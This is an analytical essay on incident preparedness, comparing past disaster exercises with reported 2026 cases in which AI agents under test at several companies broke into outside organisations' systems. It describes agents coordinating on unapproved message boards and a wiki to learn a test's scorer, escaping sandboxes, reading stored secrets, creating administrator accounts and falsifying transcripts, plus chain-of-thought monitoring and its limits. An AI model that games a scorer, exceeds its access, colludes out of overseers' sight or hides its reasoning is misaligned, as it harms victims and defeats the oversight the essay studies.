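| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | 13 | Transport out of New Orleans for people without cars |
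| Exercise Cygnus, October 2016 | Covid-19, from January 2020 in the UK | 39 | Care homes' capacity to take patients from hospitals |
| Crimson Contagion, concluded August 2019 | Covid-19, from January 2020 in the US | 5 | Who leads the federal response |

In July 2004, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gathered about 300 officials in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for Pam, an imaginary slow-moving hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care but left much of the detail for later workshops. A Senate committee that investigated Hurricane Katrina found that FEMA had cancelled most of the workshops due in the first half of 2005 because it could not find about $15,000 for participants' travel.

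Officials knew that roughly 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car. Louisiana's transport department accepted responsibility for arranging their evacuation in 2005, but the committee found that it had done nothing to prepare by the time Katrina arrived. Apparently nobody had checked on its progress. Evacuation by car went much better. Hurricane Ivan had caused huge traffic jams in September 2004 when it threatened the city but missed it. The state revised its plan for using both sides of the motorways, and more than a million people left the region before Katrina. The jams had given drivers a reason to complain, but people without cars had no similar event to point to.

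Cygnus was a three-day exercise in which more than 950 people across the UK dealt with an imaginary influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons. Eight of them had been completed by June 2020, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

In its first report, in July 2024, the inquiry blamed part of the delay on preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Departments moved staff to that work, and the board in charge of pandemic readiness did not meet for about a year. This is the clearest official account of urgent work displacing important work. Unlike the next pandemic, leaving the EU had a date fixed in law. Ministers told the inquiry that the no-deal work had also helped, for example by improving their knowledge of medicine supplies.

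Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap in preparations. Cygnus began when the imaginary virus had already spread widely, so participants practised coping with mass illness and had little reason to consider how to stop the virus from spreading. A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, dealt with a coronavirus, and its participants asked for work on quarantine and contact tracing. The inquiry criticised the government for preparing too narrowly for influenza. It recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six.

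Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of neglect. The US health department led the exercise, in which federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report from October 2019 described confusion about which agency was in charge and shortages of money and protective equipment. Covid-19 reached the US three months later. Nobody could have rebuilt the supply of masks in that time, but officials could have settled who was in charge. In March 2020, the White House transferred the lead from the health department to FEMA. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the health department's leadership of emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes, citing unclear roles among other persistent problems.

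### Exercises nobody remembers

The Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exercises are famous because disaster followed, so they can't show how often organisations ignore what they learn. Suppose 100 cities hold a flood exercise and half of them make the repairs it recommends. Floods then hit ten of the cities, five that made the repairs and five that didn't. The five that made them cope, so nobody opens an inquiry there. The other five have disasters, and all five inquiries find that officials neglected the lessons of the exercise. Someone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that cities always neglect these lessons, even though half of the 100 cities made the repairs.

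Hindsight also makes the warnings look more precise than they were. A report with 22 lessons will usually contain a few that match whatever happens next, and people then quote those few. To judge whether an exercise identified the right priorities, one would have to read its whole list as officials did, without knowing which items would matter.

The inquiries are much better evidence about why particular repairs stalled, because investigators could question officials under oath and read their emails. The reasons investigators found, such as a missing travel budget, an owner nobody supervised, and staff reassigned to work that had a deadline, could all occur at an AI company.

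### Governments rehearse AI crises

Most of the published exercises on AI involve governments. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry took part. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency used a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to test a draft guide to working together during an incident. CISA published the guide in January 2025. Testing a draft with its intended users is good practice, but it would take a later exercise or a real incident to show whether they use the guide.

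CISA's first exercise covered incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information held in any of them. That definition fits an attack on an AI system better than it fits the Saturday case, where the agent is the intruder.

More recent exercises have treated AI as the source of the trouble, but they usually have the players act as a government cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND and its partners held with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for cyberattacks. Halfway through, a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards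 became available for anyone to download. The ministers could then no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that they needed thresholds agreed in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. An AI company that has never rehearsed explaining an incident to a government would therefore slow the government's response as well as its own.

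In the United States, RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four groups that played members of the National Security Council in the same scenario. Each session lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, who needed no preparation. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and about a week later in the scenario they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

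The players' choice of response depended heavily on whom they blamed. The measures they favoured against China, terrorists or a rogue agent were incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first hours about who was responsible could have been damaging. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, and many noted that the experts needed for this mostly work for private companies. They also wanted a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and thought the United States had not done the work to write one.

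Peter Huang attended a 2025 simulation of a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), he said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. The institute mentions roles for US agencies and foreign states, but none for the laboratory's own staff.

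These sessions are useful for finding questions, which is what RAND designed its series to do, but they are poor evidence of how well anyone would respond to a real crisis. People who spend two hours in a simulated crisis without a plan will naturally ask for one, and players risk nothing by choosing a drastic option. Smith and colleagues intend to wait for many more runs before judging which policies work best.

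Participants' ratings have the same weakness. In a 2017 review of exercises for health emergencies, Skryabina and colleagues found that the evidence came largely from people's reports of their own knowledge and confidence, and that little of it covered how they performed in later emergencies. A team that leaves a hard exercise discouraged, after finding ten gaps it can now repair, has probably gained more than a team that leaves an easy one feeling ready. Records of what people did and when, such as whether the supplier got its warning by 15.20, are better measures, though they still describe a simulated incident.

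### Rehearsing the day after

AI companies hold their own exercises but publish little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 9 October 2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. These are interviewees' opinions, and Curi gives no probabilities.

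The planning that Curi describes includes red-teaming of worst cases, but it is mostly political and focuses on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that the Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and then try to act quickly against AI. They want to influence the laws that Congress would consider after a disaster. Curi does not mention anyone practising how to stop an agent, preserve evidence or warn a victim.

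OpenAI said that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement is welcome, since the company had lowered the priority of its promised safety drills in 2025. But "discuss and work through" describes a tabletop exercise. OpenAI did not say who takes part, how often the exercises happen, or whether anyone has to stop a real system, so an outsider can't tell whether the exercises cover technical response thoroughly.

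Companies have a sound reason to plan for the political aftermath of a disaster. Congress could write rules within weeks, and legislators who already understand the technology would probably write better ones. Companies also have a selfish reason. A law that halted AI development would fall mainly on them, while much of the harm from the disaster would fall on other people. Given the incentives described earlier, we should expect a company to rehearse the hearing in Congress before it rehearses the first hour of the incident, even though only rehearsing the incident could reduce the damage.

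One exercise could cover both the response to an incident and the political questioning that follows. The team would begin with the alarm and spend an hour containing the incident. The facilitator would then play a senator who asks when the company first knew, who decided to let the run continue and when the company told the victim. The players could answer only from the records they had kept during that hour. If nobody had written down who cleared the first alert, the company would learn that its incident response had a weakness and that it could not answer the senator's questions well.

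On 16 October, a week after Curi's report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices, which cover drills and severity scoring before an incident and an after-action report following it. They also define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. That definition fits the Saturday agent much better than CISA's 2024 wording did.

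More guidance may follow. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, where more than 400 participants discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some participants warned that agents may act faster than people can respond. If so, a company needs to test its automatic stops as well as its staff, and a tabletop exercise can't test the stops.

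The October practices suggest that before restarting after an incident, a company should confirm that its strengthened controls would have caught the problem, for example by replaying a recording of what the agent did. Engineers could use the same recording in a live drill, with the alarms and logs arriving in their original order, and compare their response time with that of the actual incident. They would still need to invent scenarios for failures that have not happened yet.

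## What the incidents of 2026 show

Between April and October 2026, AI agents that several companies were training or testing got into other organisations' systems, though nobody had told them to. These incidents tested the companies' preparation without warning, and involved real alarms and victims.

The table gives the main dates. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Activity stopped | Victim told | Made public | Main delays |
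|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alarm on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 8 days from breach to alarm, 1 more to notice |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | — | 10 September | By 24 September | 55 days to discovery, 29 more to notice |
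| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | About two months, including June | — | — | — | Early September | — |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | — | — | — | 30 July | At least 91 days from the earliest test to disclosure |
| Google and Meta cases involving the contractor Irregular | — | — | — | — | Meta's by 26 August | — |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Alarm within 15 minutes | — | — | By 25 September | At most 5 days to disclosure |
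| OpenAI agent and the New South Wales government | Around the start of October | — | — | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | At most 2 days to notice |

### Six weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face breach began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, without many of the safeguards that protect its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research investigated what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production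 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had at least three warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared software service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and the next day they told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again on 8 July.

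The team that responded on 5 July did competent computer security work and kept the evidence. But OpenAI says the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. The people who handled the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. A rule requiring someone to read every earlier alert about a test before anyone restarts it might have brought the three reports together.

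All three of the alarms in OpenAI's account came at a weekend. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays.

OpenAI could have foreseen this general kind of failure, though probably not the details. MyJoyOnline recalls that in September 2024 an earlier OpenAI model escaped its container during a test to get an answer it needed, though the episode stayed within the company's own systems. Cooperation among hundreds of agents was harder to predict. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises. This was a warning sign, because an agent that keeps working on an impossible exercise has little left to try except cheating. Those 198 exercises, 22 per cent of the total, accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

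OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and had published a summary of it in May, the month of the first warning. After the breach, the company acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Besides the promised rules on who may pause or restart work, it began drawing up a list of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised cooperation between agents. The existing plan presumably hadn't settled these points clearly enough.

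On 26 August, OpenAI published two accounts of the breach that differ in how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary for general readers it wrote "should have" instead.

### A Sunday morning in July

OpenAI stopped the test only after the agents had attacked its own systems. The alarm came at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, just after five in the morning at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. At 14.43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At 16.48 an agent created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17.37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm.

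The 30-minute default that OpenAI adopted afterwards could have made a large difference. Even if the alert had taken another 30 minutes to reach someone, staff would have paused the runs by 13.03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. This comparison slightly favours the new rule, because staff might not have treated the alarm as severe. It showed only unusual account activity, which they traced to the test later.

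Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion days earlier. Its monitoring uses language models to sort security alerts, and they picked out the attack from the routine alerts. According to Dubach, a blogger who reconstructed the events, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. But the agents were running at OpenAI, so Hugging Face could remove them only from its own machines. From 13 to 19 July, some of them attacked OpenAI's internal network instead.

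iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the attack well after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI's own dates agree, since its alarm came six days after the cut-off.

The responders at Hugging Face found a gap in their preparations when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. This is a good example of preparedness because it takes little work ahead of time and is harder to arrange once an attack has begun.

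The two companies discovered the connection when OpenAI, as an ordinary courtesy, told Hugging Face about credentials it had found. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, before OpenAI understood what had happened, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and got in touch so that Hugging Face could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident, and that it had found one of OpenAI's network addresses in its investigation. The reply gave OpenAI much of the explanation.

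### Telling the victims

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face breach, and found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August.

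Two weeks later, OpenAI published its promise to clarify who coordinates notices to affected outsiders. It then took another 15 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

The email reached an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 am on 10 September. Agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The public knew by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

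From 18 June to 10 September is 84 days, or 83 if both dates are put in the same country's time, since the first is American and the second Australian. OpenAI didn't know about the access for up to 55 of those days. For at least 29 days it knew but had not told the agency, and better monitoring would not have shortened that delay.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He said the delay occurred partly because the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not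 good enough’*. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", which was already evident from its contact with Hugging Face on 20 July.

A response plan that specified how certain staff must be before sending a first message, as suggested for the Saturday case, would have dealt with the first reason. To deal with the second, the plan could require staff to contact a government's national cyber agency as well as the office that runs the affected website. In a case like this, the victim depends entirely on the developer's willingness to report the breach. Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email, this one might never have become known.

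OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company now notifies those affected immediately, and that it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the practice will last, because it is a single case and OpenAI sent the notice while parliament was preparing to question the company.

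OpenAI confirmed another incident only after the news agency Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes how agents used a nearly dormant programming wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. Independent researchers found that the activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but didn't say in its statement when it had learned of the activity.

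OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework. A standard would help with public disclosure, since American reporting laws have gaps like those described earlier, but a company doesn't need one to tell the owner of an affected website.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and a shared contractor

Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces them to misconfigured tests dating back to April and reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release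 testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These disclosures came close together, although the events were apparently more spread out. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's breach led its competitors to search their own records. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. If Anthropic learned of the April tests only through such a search, its ordinary monitoring had failed to detect them for about three months.

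Anthropic had a plan and an AI Incident Commander, but none of the three example scenarios in its 2025 policy described a model attacking an outsider during a test. This omission resembles the missing branches in the fault-tree experiments, although Anthropic may have had a longer internal list.

The cases at Google and Meta both involved Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to test their models. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also mentioned incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, and described them as separate from the Hugging Face attack. A contractor that serves several developers creates a risk of common-cause failure, since one mistake in its test network could let out several companies' models.

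The same contractor's involvement in both incidents doesn't establish that this happened. If one contractor ran 60 per cent of the industry's outside security tests (an invented figure), two unrelated incidents in such tests would both involve it 36 per cent of the time. To establish it, investigators would have to find the same fault in both cases, such as a shared configuration file. Even then, a fault at the contractor could not explain the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

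The more convincing common cause is that developers guarded their tests less carefully than their products. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's customer products. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual protections, and Anthropic's breaches began with misconfigured tests. Developers have a good reason to remove some safeguards during a test, because they can't otherwise measure what the model can do. But the test environment then has to contain the model without those safeguards, and the people monitoring it need at least as much authority to stop a run as those who monitor the public product.

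Deciding who may stop a test is harder when a contractor is involved, because the contractor's staff may see the alarm first while the developer controls the model. Their contract can allow either side to stop a test without asking the other, and require the contractor to warn all its clients when it finds a fault in its own set-up.

### Would the newer monitoring have helped?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". In this monitoring, a model reads an agent's chain of thought, the working notes the agent produces before acting, and flags signs of misbehaviour.

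The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. A monitor that can read such notes should flag some of them.

However, OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. In its review of old runs, it used the investigation's findings to make its monitor better at detecting similar behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI assessed it on behaviour it had already been improved to detect. A fairer test would run the monitor, unchanged, on incidents that played no part in its development. OpenAI could use the Medicare and wiki cases if it hasn't already trained the monitor on them.

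The claim also leaves out false alarms. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them (both figures are hypothetical), staff would have received 200 false alarms along with the real alert. OpenAI would need to publish how many alerts staff receive in a typical week for outsiders to judge how much attention the real one would have got.

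The June alert showed that paging responders does not guarantee a stop. An extra day's warning would have helped only if they had acted differently, so the more important change is the rule requiring them to pause when in doubt.

OpenAI already had similar monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. Monitoring those tests would have taken computing power and a decision to switch on an existing tool, but no new discovery.

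Two findings cast doubt on how long this method will keep working. Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its next model, Astra, reveals about possible misbehaviour in its chain of thought. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked.

The incident of 20 September gives better evidence than the claim about July, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. An agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This appears to be the case mentioned earlier in which the alarm came within 15 minutes, a great improvement on the eight days in July. But the September incident was easier to detect, because staff were already watching that run closely.

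METR's investigation can't be used to judge whether OpenAI's response was adequate. OpenAI excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and the later attack on its internal systems from the scope. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of their drafting judgements.

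David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for access and so can't press them too hard. METR praised OpenAI's openness, and OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged companies to allow independent root-cause investigations, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

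### Pauses, staff moves and new monitoring

OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

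OpenAI gave reasons other than the breach. Sam Altman said in an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also cited Astra's expected abilities as a separate reason for the new safeguards.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), two days after describing it as still on hold. The incident of 20 September happened less than four weeks later. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

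Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests of its models and for several weeks paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product work usually comes first, and it took a public breach to change that. A manager can still move the engineers back if a product launch runs late.

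OpenAI's spending changed too. In early October it was paying more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of old records for incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. Ten days of that search cost as much as a year of the hypothetical preparedness programme described earlier. The search covers runs dating back to November 2025, and much of this spending may stop when it ends. Kwon said that the share of computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

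Changes built into software are more likely to last than pauses or temporary staff assignments. OpenAI announced Control Room in November, four months after the breach, which suggests that work on stopping runs continued after the initial alarm. OpenAI's monitoring requirement for capable models using tools is also a standing rule. Both could still weaken if engineers get more and more exemptions. Outsiders could track this if OpenAI published quarterly figures for the share of runs under monitoring and the number of staff assigned to response.

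Australia may add outside pressure. Its government set up a taskforce after the Medicare case and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a duty to report incidents.

### Neglect or new kinds of failure

These events could show either that the companies neglected preparation until it became urgent or that they found, disclosed and corrected new kinds of failure.

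The argument that OpenAI neglected this work rests mostly on what it already had before the breach. It had monitors but hadn't applied them to the tests, and it had warnings that didn't reach the people in charge. It had lowered the priority of safety drills 15 months earlier, and a drill about an agent on somebody else's servers might have revealed that on-call staff were unsure when to stop a run. Once the breach was public, OpenAI found the money, staff and computing power for repairs within weeks. That doesn't prove the same work was easy to choose beforehand, since engineers also learned from the breach what to repair. But OpenAI could have written clearer rules on who may stop a run without learning anything new.

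The companies' strongest defence is their record on disclosure and correction. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement on the day it found the link, told the public the next day and later published a detailed timeline of its own mistakes. It also searched old records for breaches that the victims might never have discovered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another success, in which staff paused a long-running internal model and later restored it. Some of the agents' behaviour, such as dividing work among hundreds of copies, was also new on this scale.

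That defence is weaker on detection. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and independent researchers and Reuters exposed the wiki case. OpenAI found the Medicare access itself but waited four weeks to report it. The evidence fits neglect better before 19 July and correction better afterwards, though the Medicare delay is a serious exception.

Hindsight affects how we read these warnings, as it does with old exercise reports. Suppose OpenAI's responders handled 100 alerts (an invented figure) in the two weeks before the breach. An investigator who knows the outcome will go straight to the one that mattered, while the person on call saw 100 that looked much alike. This excuses the late-May team more than the June responders, who had correctly worked out that agents were using a message board to move through the network but misjudged how much it mattered. People make this kind of mistake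 after a near miss, when nothing terrible has happened yet.

The incidents that companies prevented are mostly missing from the record. If one developer stops 19 of 20 dangerous runs and another fails to stop its only one, outsiders see one breach at each. The record also depends on whether companies search for past incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have published embarrassing cases partly because they reviewed their old runs, and a developer that never looked would have nothing to disclose.
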